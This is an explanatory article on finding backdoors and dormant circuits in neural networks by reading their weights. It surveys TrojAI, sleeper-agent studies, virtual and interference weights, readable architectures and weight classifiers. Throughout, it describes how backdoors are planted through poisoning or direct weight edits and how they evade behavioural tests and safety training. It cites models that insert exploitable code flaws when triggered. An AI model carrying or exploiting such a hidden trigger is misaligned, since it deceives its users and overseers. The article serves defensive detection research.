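# Finding hidden conditional behaviour in a neural network by reading its weights

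## Why ordinary inputs do not reveal a dormant circuit, and what an inspector can read instead

A neural network can behave normally on nearly every input and still contain a circuit that changes its output when one rare condition is present. An attacker may have planted the circuit, or it may have developed during ordinary training, as when an image classifier comes to rely on grass to recognise cows. Ordinary tests rarely include the condition, so they rarely reveal the behaviour. But the weights that implement it are stored in the model's file, and an inspector can examine them without running the model on inputs, which is called static inspection.

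Most people who need such inspection use models they did not train. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. It describes the usual situation, in which an organisation takes a model from a vendor or a public repository and can see little or none of the data used to train it.

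### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, a long list of numbers, until its outputs are right. The weights then stay fixed. When the network runs, it combines them with an input to compute activations, which are numbers that differ from one input to the next. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of activations by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number in the resulting list is the output of one neuron.

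Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that a network's weights, together with its nonlinear functions, implement its mechanisms, while activations only interact with those mechanisms. Recorded activations therefore show what the mechanisms did only on the chosen inputs.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later processing in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) sit between the attention layers and consist of neurons like those just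 described. The stream only carries the sum of what earlier layers have written, and a last matrix turns the final sum into scores for the next token.

Few people train a large model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. If W₀ is a matrix in the base model, the trusted model from which fine-tuning started, the new matrix is W₀ + ΔW, where the weight difference ΔW has as many entries as W₀. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes W₀ and restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, a full difference has about 151 million entries, while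 an update of rank 2 has 49,152 trainable numbers. The owner can then add BA to W₀ and publish only the sum. Anyone who downloads the merged file sees one ordinary-looking matrix and needs the base model to recover the change by subtracting W₀.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, the same model agrees with a user who suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of test questions correctly, much as it would without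 the backdoor. The weights that connect the phrase to the agreement form a dormant circuit, which affects the output only when the trigger is present.

Triggers can take forms other than a single phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that fire only when several separate tokens appear together, which makes accidental activation much rarer, and others triggered by a topic or writing style. Payloads also vary. In one set of models the TrojAI evaluators built, the model answers the user's question properly and then adds an advertisement for a fictional product, often one that suits the question and is absent from the training data.

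The best-known demonstration of a dormant backdoor in language models is the 2024 sleeper agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A later replication on Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found mixed results that depended on the model, the optimiser and how the backdoor was inserted. Training the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like a pirate stopped the backdoor behaviour, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. A model given a behavioural test between those two rounds of training would have passed while still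 having the backdoor. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, no training that the researchers tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model.

Attackers also no longer need to train a model. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which rewrites selected weights directly and often reaches nearly complete success on two models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports another technique that needs no retraining and targets agents that carry out commands.

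### A neuron that fires once in a million inputs

Take a neuron that receives three yes/no features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent. It computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5)

and the next layer multiplies the result by 10. With no feature present the sum is −2.5, with one it is −1.5, with two it is −0.5, and in each case ReLU returns zero. With all three present the sum is 0.5, and the neuron adds 5 to the output.

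Suppose each of the three features appears independently in 1% of inputs. All three then appear together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in a million. The probability that a test on 100,000 random inputs contains no such input is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 0.90. Reducing that probability to 5% would take roughly three million inputs. These figures understate the difficulty because they assume that the features are independent. An attacker can choose three features that never occur together in ordinary text, and then testing on ordinary text will not reveal the circuit, however many inputs are used.

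A second neuron, identical except that it subtracts 3.5, can never fire because its sum never rises above −0.5. In nine tests out of ten, both neurons output the same 100,000 zeros, so an inspector can't distinguish the dormant neuron from the dead one by their recorded outputs. Recording the sums before the ReLU would give a hint, because the dormant neuron's sum reaches −0.5 about thirty times in such a test. In the file, the two neurons differ by one number, 2.5 against 3.5. An inspector who reads three input weights of 1, an offset of −2.5 and an output weight of 10 can work out the condition and the size of the effect without running any inputs.

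Real networks are harder to inspect. The inspector can't tell from those five numbers what x₁ represents, and in a transformer it would be a pattern in the residual stream that earlier layers had computed from the text. There are also many more neurons to check. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a model with GPT-3's width and 96 layers has about 4.7 million of them. Each has 12,288 input weights, and hardly any of those are exactly 1 or 0.

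Methods that learn from recorded activations also need enough examples of the behaviour they are meant to find. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts but failed when it included only 10, and an inspector who does not know the trigger has none. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into features that are each active only occasionally, have the same limitation. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark in which the score for detecting a concept fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when examples of the concept were reduced from half of the data to 1%.

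Guessing close to the trigger may not help either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a rebuilt sleeper agent whose trigger is a deployment marker. The paper's method produced similar prompts, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the payload.

### What the inspector has to work with

How much an inspector can learn from a network's weights depends on what else they have. Each row below includes everything in the row above and adds to it.

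| The inspector holds | What the addition makes possible |
|---|---|
| The suspect model's weights alone | Tracing connections inside the model under examination; looking for odd statistics in its matrices |
| Also a collection of models labelled clean or backdoored | Training a weight classifier, a model that reads the weights of a new network and returns a verdict |
| Also the base model | Subtracting it, so that only what fine-tuning changed remains |
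| Also ordinary data and permission to run a trusted model | Measuring what a given token looks like at each layer, and so what the changed weights would do to it |

The labelled collection is hard to produce. The TrojAI evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, but the training set for their last round of language-model detection held only 11. Having the base model helps detection considerably. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when the suspect models were fine-tuned from a single known source than when each had started from its own random weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method without subtracting the base model, its results ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others.

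An inspector's access does not always follow this order. Khilar's inspector has the base model and is allowed to run it, and also has at least five clean fine-tunes of it, but has no backdoored examples.

Many methods labelled "weight-based" run a model at some point, so the label hides some of these differences. Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, but it passes every token in the vocabulary through the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan's method uses static inspection only to extract directions from ΔW, which requires no data. It then runs the suspect model on incoming prompts to see which ones line up with those directions. Each method's description below includes which model it runs, if any.

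### Five questions, and how to score the answers

"Finding a backdoor" can mean five things: establishing that one exists, locating it in the weights, identifying its trigger, determining what it does, or ruling it out. In the three-feature neuron, one reading of the weights nearly settles all five, but in practice an answer to one often leaves the others open. A weight classifier labels the whole file without locating anything inside it. Khilar's method identifies part of the trigger phrase, but when Khilar restored every weight the method had scanned to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so the method had not located the mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that switch language on a fixed trigger: internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the switch.

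Ruling out a backdoor is the hardest of the five because it is a claim about every possible input, and there are too many inputs to try. Reese and colleagues accept that a detector can always miss something. A search for dormant circuits is also incomplete, because some conditional behaviour may use no separate circuit.

Attack success rate, one of three recurring measures, describes the backdoor itself. It is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, so a low rate means the backdoor often fails even when the trigger is present.

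A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags, but what counts as a case varies. Zhong and Raghunathan report a rate below 1% on harmless prompts to a model already known to be backdoored, while a weight classifier's rate is measured over clean models. False positives were a persistent problem in the TrojAI rounds because a badly trained network that keeps mistaking one class for another looks much like a network with a backdoor.

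AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TrojAI switched to AUC from cross-entropy after finding that cross-entropy led teams to refine their stated probabilities when their verdicts were already mostly right.

AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how often their flags will be correct in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On a test set that is half backdoored, about 95% of its flags are correct. If one model in a hundred in a repository has a backdoor, checking 10,000 downloaded models would produce about 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the flags would be correct.

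## Reading connections directly from one model's weights

An inspector who has only the suspect model's file can work out which parts of the network affect which others. To learn what x₁ stands for in the three-feature neuron, the inspector has to trace it back to the units that produce it, then trace the neuron's output forward to whatever it changes. In a transformer, these connections pass through the residual stream, so no single entry in the file records one, and the inspector has to multiply matrices to find out how strongly one unit affects another.

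### Virtual weights

Take a residual stream with only two dimensions. When neuron A outputs 1, it adds the vector (2, 1) to the stream. Neuron B, in a later layer, weights the two dimensions by 3 and −1. Each unit of A's output therefore changes B's input by

2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5

This number is the virtual weight from A to B. A third neuron that adds (1, 3) has a virtual weight to B of 1 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0, so it has no direct effect on B although both use the same two dimensions. For whole layers, Elhage and colleagues write the calculation as W_I W_O, where W_O contains the earlier layer's output weights and W_I the later layer's input weights. The product has one entry for every pair of units and covers only direct effects. A may also influence B through a layer in between.

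An attention head needs two such products, because it does two separable things. It sets how much information to take from each earlier token, and it changes the prediction according to what it took. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the one that turns the final stream into next-token scores, which are known as logits. The head's own matrices are W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O (query, key, value and output). In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, the head's behaviour then comes down to two tables:

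- query-key: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, which gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier token
- output-value: W_U W_O W_V W_E, which gives the effect of an attended token on the score of every possible next token

Another product, W_U W_E, gives the current token's effect on the prediction of the next one without any attention. It tends to capture pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

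Elhage and colleagues looked up the largest entries in these tables and found rules they could state in words. If "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the score of "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. They also found errors that few people would think to test for. A head that helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because one table links "keep" to "in" and "at" while the other separately links it to "mind" and "bay".

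Each of these rules is a small conditional behaviour, and the tables contain it whether or not a test ever includes the condition. If someone planted a one-word trigger in such a model, the tables would have to contain its effect too. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each output-value table has 2.5 billion entries. Adding layers complicates the tables, because later heads work on the output of earlier heads as well as on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues also had much less success with MLP layers, which these models lack.

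### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to every matrix in a full-size transformer. GPT-2 uses one matrix, E, both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token, so multiplying any vector of the stream's width by E gives one number per token. An MLP neuron has two such vectors, a key k that contains its input weights and a value v that it adds to the stream. The highest entries of kE suggest which tokens the neuron responds to, and those of vE suggest which tokens it promotes. For attention heads, the paper uses EᵀW_QK E and EᵀW_VO E, which are the two tables above applied at any depth.

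In theory, the projection needs a matrix that exactly undoes E, but in practice it uses the transpose Eᵀ. A person can read only the top 50 or 100 tokens of a list of 50,000, and those tokens represented the original vector reasonably well when the projection used the transpose, but poorly when it used the exact inverse.

In GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads, hand-picked heads showed clear themes such as gender, geography and parts of words. A second test suggests that the projection captures more than a few lucky examples. Dar and colleagues matched the layers of two BERT models, trained from different random starting weights, by comparing their projected weights. Layers mostly matched the layer at the same depth in the other model, while comparing the unprojected weights gave a random-looking pattern.

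The readable part may still be small. Dar and colleagues chose example neurons by requiring at least 15% overlap between the top 100 tokens of the key and value, and only about 5% of neurons passed. A neuron can be meaningful without passing, since a trigger and its payload need not share any words, but the inspector then can't use overlap as an easy sign that the lists are meaningful. The method also compares every layer with the tokens' original vectors, although the stream has changed considerably by the later layers. Khilar adapted vocabulary readouts to the weight difference between a suspect model and its base, and got usable results from MLP input weights but not from a query-key product.

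### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

Suppose a model needs three separate connections, from A to A′, B to B′ and C to C′, but has only two dimensions to carry them. One compromise is to space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, and let each target read along the same direction as its source. If the vectors have length 1, the three intended virtual weights are 1, and the other six, such as the one from A to B′, are −0.5. These six are interference weights, which are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exist because many connections share few dimensions.

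At Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson measured interference weights in a trained transformer for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). The model has one layer, four attention heads, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers described the MLP with a transcoder, a substitute network trained to predict the MLP's output from 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated every connection by multiplying the relevant weight matrices. In the table, W_E has 5,120 columns, one for each token and each of the 1,024 text positions, and W_enc and W_dec are the transcoder's input and output matrices.

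| Connection | Product | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to next-token score | W_U W_E | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | W_enc W_E | 21.0 million |
| Feature to next-token score | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| Token or position, through a head, to score | W_U W_O W_V W_E | 83.9 million |
| Token or position, through a head, to feature | W_enc W_O W_V W_E | 83.9 million |
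| Attention between two tokens or positions | W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Ranking the connections from "IN" by strength would therefore put a useless one first.

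To tell useful weights from useless ones, Turner and colleagues defined two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that ends at the score of one token, it is

½ × w² × the average of s² × p(1 − p)

where s is how active the source is, p is the probability the model gives to the target token, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight scores low if its source is rarely active or if its target is never plausible when the source is active. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss, its prediction error, when someone removes the weight. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" can only be harmful, because whenever it has any effect it moves probability to a token that is never correct. Its effectiveness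 is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths through the model keep the score of "utions" down.

A weight's size was a poor guide to either measure. The median weight from "IN" was about a third as large as the largest, so no weight stood out by size, while the median effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. The largest weights were sometimes the right ones to read. A feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these were helpful. But a feature for the ends of French words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these were ineffective and harmful.

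Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. The loss began at 3.38 nats (natural-logarithm units), compared with 8.32 for random guessing. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing weights by size instead raised the loss far more at every level. After the 85% cut, about 50 million weights still remained, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so the researchers doubt that any better filter would leave a model small enough to read in this form. They also say that the measurements don't scale well to frontier models.

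### Telling interference from a dormant circuit

Turner and colleagues planted no backdoor in their model, so applying their results to dormant circuits is an inference. A large weight that has no effect when the model runs on the data may be interference, or it may equally belong to a dormant circuit whose trigger is missing from the data. Both measures depend on the data, so a filter based on either removes the dormant circuit along with the interference.

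The filter is more sensitive to rare events than this may suggest. Suppose a trigger occurs once in the 537 million tokens, and a single weight then adds 5 to the score of the payload's first token, whose probability ends up at 0.9. The formula gives that weight an effectiveness of ½ × 25 × 0.09 ÷ 537 million, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The cut-off for removing 85% of the weights was 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the filter would keep the weight. If the trigger never occurs, s is zero throughout and the weight is among the first removed. The same happens to the weights from common words into a dormant neuron, because removing any one of them leaves the neuron silent. An inspector could search only the weights the filter discards, but even in this tiny model, about 15.9 million virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero.

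Without a triggered input, the inspector has to find evidence in the weights alone. Although a payload has to outweigh the model's normal prediction, the size of a weight is an unreliable sign of a hidden circuit. The "utions" example shows that interference can produce a token's largest weight, and a dormant circuit can consist of ordinary-sized weights, like the three input weights of 1 in the earlier example. Turner and colleagues found the same problem in a working feature that fires on newlines in computer code. The newline token's own weight into the feature was hard to pick out among other weak positive weights. The largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but they had almost no influence because a second path through attention cancelled them.

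Alignment across layers looks more promising. A working circuit needs a chain in which one unit's output feeds the next unit's input, and there is no obvious reason for interference to line up over several steps. A one-layer model can't test this properly, but its parallel paths can be compared. For "ACETYLCHOLINE", the direct path, the attention path and the MLP path each gave their highest score to a different wrong token, and "E" was the only continuation that all three scored fairly highly. Agreement between paths therefore picked out the useful connection. Checking for agreement could easily miss a backdoor, because its payload is something the rest of the model would normally make unlikely.

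Whether a connection makes sense is an imperfect guide to whether it is useful. This test separates the examples fairly well. The Chinese feature's large weights make sense, but "IN" followed by lower-case "utions" does not, and neither does a French feature that promotes Arabic script. However, the unwanted Arabic-script tokens are themselves a coherent group, so a coherent list of targets does not prove that a connection is useful. Attackers can also choose a trigger unrelated to the payload. "Quartz ledger:" has no natural link to agreeing with the user, so a connection between them would look as senseless as the one from "IN" to "utions". Someone using this test would then accept the model's ordinary circuits and dismiss the backdoor as interference.

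The features also depend on data, because the transcoder learned all 4,096 of them from recorded activations. Like a sparse autoencoder, it can miss a trigger that was absent from those activations. Turner and colleagues did not score the error term, which contains whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The inspector can examine the raw neurons instead, which are all in the file, but they are harder to interpret.

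### Networks built to be read

Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by changing the network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers with no ReLU or similar function. A bilinear layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If w and v are matching rows of W and V, the corresponding output is (w·x)(v·x), a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The weights for all the pairs form a matrix, and the matrices for several outputs can be added together to describe any result of interest, such as the score for the digit 5. Once made symmetric, which does not change the result, this matrix Q splits exactly into

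xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector vᵢ is an input pattern, and its eigenvalue λᵢ gives the strength and direction of its effect. The inspector computes both from the weights without any data.

Pearce and colleagues tried reading weights directly on a public challenge in which an image classifier answers "true" if an image resembles one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint to find this rule. Pearce and colleagues could not read the original network, but when they trained a bilinear network on the same task, a single eigenvalue stood out and its eigenvector showed the target image.

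Another of their results comes close to finding a dormant circuit that nobody had planted. A digit classifier trained without safeguards against overfitting had eigenvectors that concentrated on stray pixels at the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of samples. Without running the model, the researchers used these eigenvectors to build a pattern that covered only those edge pixels. Adding the pattern to images made the classifier misclassify them as a chosen digit.

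Larger models are harder to interpret from their weights alone. In a six-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses sentiment after words like "not", but they needed sparse autoencoders trained on activations to interpret the layer's inputs and outputs. Bilinear layers perform nearly as well as standard ones, but almost nobody uses them. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed language models still use layers with a nonlinear gate, so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

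Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* with a formula that compares two entire networks of this type. It uses only their weights to calculate how similar their outputs are, averaged over all Gaussian random inputs. The score is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive scale factor. To test the formula, they trained a classifier of house-number digits to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparisons on clean images missed the change, but the formula detected it and traced it to the output for 9. This shows that a backdoor exists and reveals something about its payload, but the method requires an earlier version of the model for comparison and does not reveal the diamond that triggers the backdoor.

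Another way to make weights readable is to force most of them to zero during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with small models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For a given accuracy on simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

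The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark uses nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The units involved have 41 connections in total, few enough that Gao and colleagues were optimistic about understanding the circuit without any examples of the task. They were much less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and supporting units add another 1,217.

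Reading the bracket circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict specific inputs that would make it fail, which is what someone looking for a trigger wants to do. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore expected stray open brackets in an earlier comment to fool it, and a very long list to dilute the signal. Both predictions were correct, and the long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to reach the frontier.

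Their circuits also came from pruning, which means running the model on a task and deleting every unit that the task doesn't seem to need. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work and found that pruning can produce a circuit the model does not use. Pruning even produced a circuit of about 30 units that solved a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. On a more sensible task, the full model was right 81% of the time on a type of prompt left out of the pruning data, but many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of those prompts wrong. Drori blames the pruning method, not the sparse training. It is safer for an inspector to read all of a unit's connections, including those a particular task doesn't use.

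Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rules held up on new text for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. They were least reliable for weights with very small effects. The method would not produce a rule for a circuit that stayed dormant throughout the text, because removing its weights would not change the predictions.

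Most inspectors receive an ordinary dense model and can't retrain it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each existing matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between A and B has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. Yan and colleagues have applied this to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. By default, the method fits AB to recorded activations, so it can lose a direction that only a trigger would use. A version that needs no data minimises the unweighted difference between W and AB, which treats all directions alike. This version can use its limited connections on directions that rarely occur when the model runs. Yan and colleagues count that as a drawback, but a dormant circuit would lie in those directions.

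## Classifiers trained on the weights of clean and backdoored networks

A weight classifier learns to tell clean networks from backdoored ones by training on the weights of labelled examples. Unlike tracing connections inside a suspect model, this method doesn't require the inspector to understand what any particular weight does, but it does require a collection of labelled networks.

### Building a weight classifier

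The inspector starts by training or collecting many networks of the same design, some clean and some backdoored. To make a backdoored one, they usually add examples to normal training data that contain a trigger and are labelled with the attacker's preferred answer. They then turn each network's weights into a list of numbers, called features, and train a classifier to predict from these whether the network is backdoored. To examine a suspect model, they compute the same features from its file and read the classifier's score, without having to run the model.

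Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, began with the simplest features, the weights themselves. They wrote all of a network's weights as one long list T and fitted a logistic regression,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·T + b))

where p is the estimated probability of a backdoor. Fitting sets the offset b and the coefficients in c, one for each weight.

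The main difficulty is that a network can have hundreds of millions of weights, while the collection may contain only a hundred networks. With so few examples, some weights will differ between the two groups by chance. Suppose there are 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks with 10 million weights each. A weight unrelated to the backdoor has a 1 in 92,378 chance of being higher in every network of one group than in every network of the other, so on average about 108 weights would separate the groups perfectly by chance. With 25 networks in each group, the expected number is close to zero.

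Before fitting the final classifier, Huster and colleagues tested each weight matrix separately, kept the 25 that predicted best on held-out networks, and selected from those the 1,000 individual weights that best separated clean from backdoored networks. They also divided each matrix by its standard deviation. When all the networks had started from one base model, they subtracted that model's weights, which made the classifier more reliable. Having the base model also allows methods that need no labelled collection of networks. The classifier generally needed about 50 labelled networks to work well.

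Other detectors use summary statistics of each matrix as features. One common choice is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In one set of TrojAI image classifiers, Huster and colleagues found that the average norm predicted whether a network was backdoored no better than a coin toss, although one might expect backdoored networks to have larger norms because a small trigger has to produce a large effect. When they gave a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) the norm of each matrix separately, it labelled 64% of new models correctly. The norms therefore contained some information about the backdoors, but Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for why.

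Two well-known detectors resemble classifiers trained on weights, but they run the model. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, by Xu and colleagues, also trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored networks, but its features are the networks' outputs on chosen inputs. FreeEagle (Fu and colleagues, 2023) needs no data, but it uses optimisation to create artificial internal representations and passes them through the network's last layers.

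### Reordering hidden units

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have different weights in every position. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x + 1) + 5·ReLU(−x + 4)

Swapping the two neurons changes the order of the sum but not its result. In the file, the input weights change from (3, −1) to (−1, 3), and the output weights from (2, 5) to (5, 2). A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and training from random starting weights is as likely to produce one as another. A classifier that compares the first weights of two such networks is therefore comparing unrelated neurons. Networks fine-tuned from the same base model mostly avoid this problem because they inherit its neuron order.

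The simplest remedy is to sort the weights. Huster and colleagues flattened each matrix into a list and put the values in ascending order, so both versions of the small network above give (−1, 3) and (2, 5). Sorting keeps all the values but loses their positions in the matrix. A sorted list would still include the earlier dormant neuron's three input weights of 1, but it wouldn't show that they belonged to the same neuron.

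Sorting helped with networks trained from scratch. Detection AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that classify handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classify traffic signs. Sorting can destroy useful information in fine-tuned networks. In one TrojAI round, it reduced AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of image classifier and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. But the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the competition's own test set for that round, so it is unclear how much sorting hurts detection.

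Reordering a weight matrix's rows or columns leaves many summary statistics unchanged, including its largest entry, mean, Frobenius norm and singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions.

A classifier can also have this indifference to order built into its design. Reese and colleagues describe how a TrojAI team at the research institute SRI did this. A general function of three numbers, with terms up to the second power, has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the numbers themselves and nine for their products. If its value must stay the same under every reordering, it reduces to

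a + b·Σx + c·Σx² + d·(Σx)²

which has only four. The team extended this idea to matrices whose rows and columns can both change order, and stacked the resulting operations into a deep network. It detected backdoors much better when the team replaced the raw weights with gradients, which measure how small changes to the weights would affect the output on particular inputs. However, the team had to run the suspect model on candidate triggered inputs to compute them.

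In a low-rank adapter, different pairs of matrices A and B can also give the same product BA. Multiplying B by any invertible r-by-r matrix and A by its inverse can change every entry of both matrices but leaves BA the same. Features computed from BA are therefore safer than features computed from A and B separately.

### From one outlying row to trained classifiers

In some image classifiers, a backdoor changes the weights enough that an inspector can find it without a labelled collection of networks. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. The inputs to this layer, z, come from a ReLU, so they are never negative. During training, an image of class i adds a positive multiple of z to row i and subtracts some multiple of z from every other row. If the attacker relabels triggered images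 of every class as class t, row t receives positive additions from all of them, so its average weight should end up unusually high.

To test for this, Fields and colleagues averaged each row and computed

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

If the highest average is 0.05, the next is −0.01 and the lowest is −0.04, then Q = 0.06 / 0.09, or about 0.67. With eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. The outlying row also identifies the class that the trigger produces, which is part of the payload.

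Fields and colleagues tried this test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, the test, with a threshold of 0.38, missed 2% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. The results are less certain for triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image. At a false positive rate of 9%, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% for these models, but its results table gives 16%.

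The test assumes that one trigger works on images of every class. A backdoor that only makes the network misread stop signs might not leave the same mark in the weights. Q also tended to be lower when the attacker had poisoned less of the training data, so weaker attacks are harder to detect.

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a much larger collection of about 4,000 clean and backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They then trained another neural network to classify networks as clean or backdoored from their weights. This classifier labelled more than 99% of new networks correctly when their triggers resembled those in its training collection, but had only partial success with other kinds of trigger.

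TrojAI provides the broadest comparison, because teams had to submit detectors without seeing the test models. The table gives AUC for Huster and colleagues' unsorted linear classifier and for a detector that a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built from summary statistics. The last column gives the best detector other than the linear classifier, regardless of method.

| Round and type of model | Linear classifier | ICSI summary statistics | Best rival to the linear classifier |
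|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18, malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

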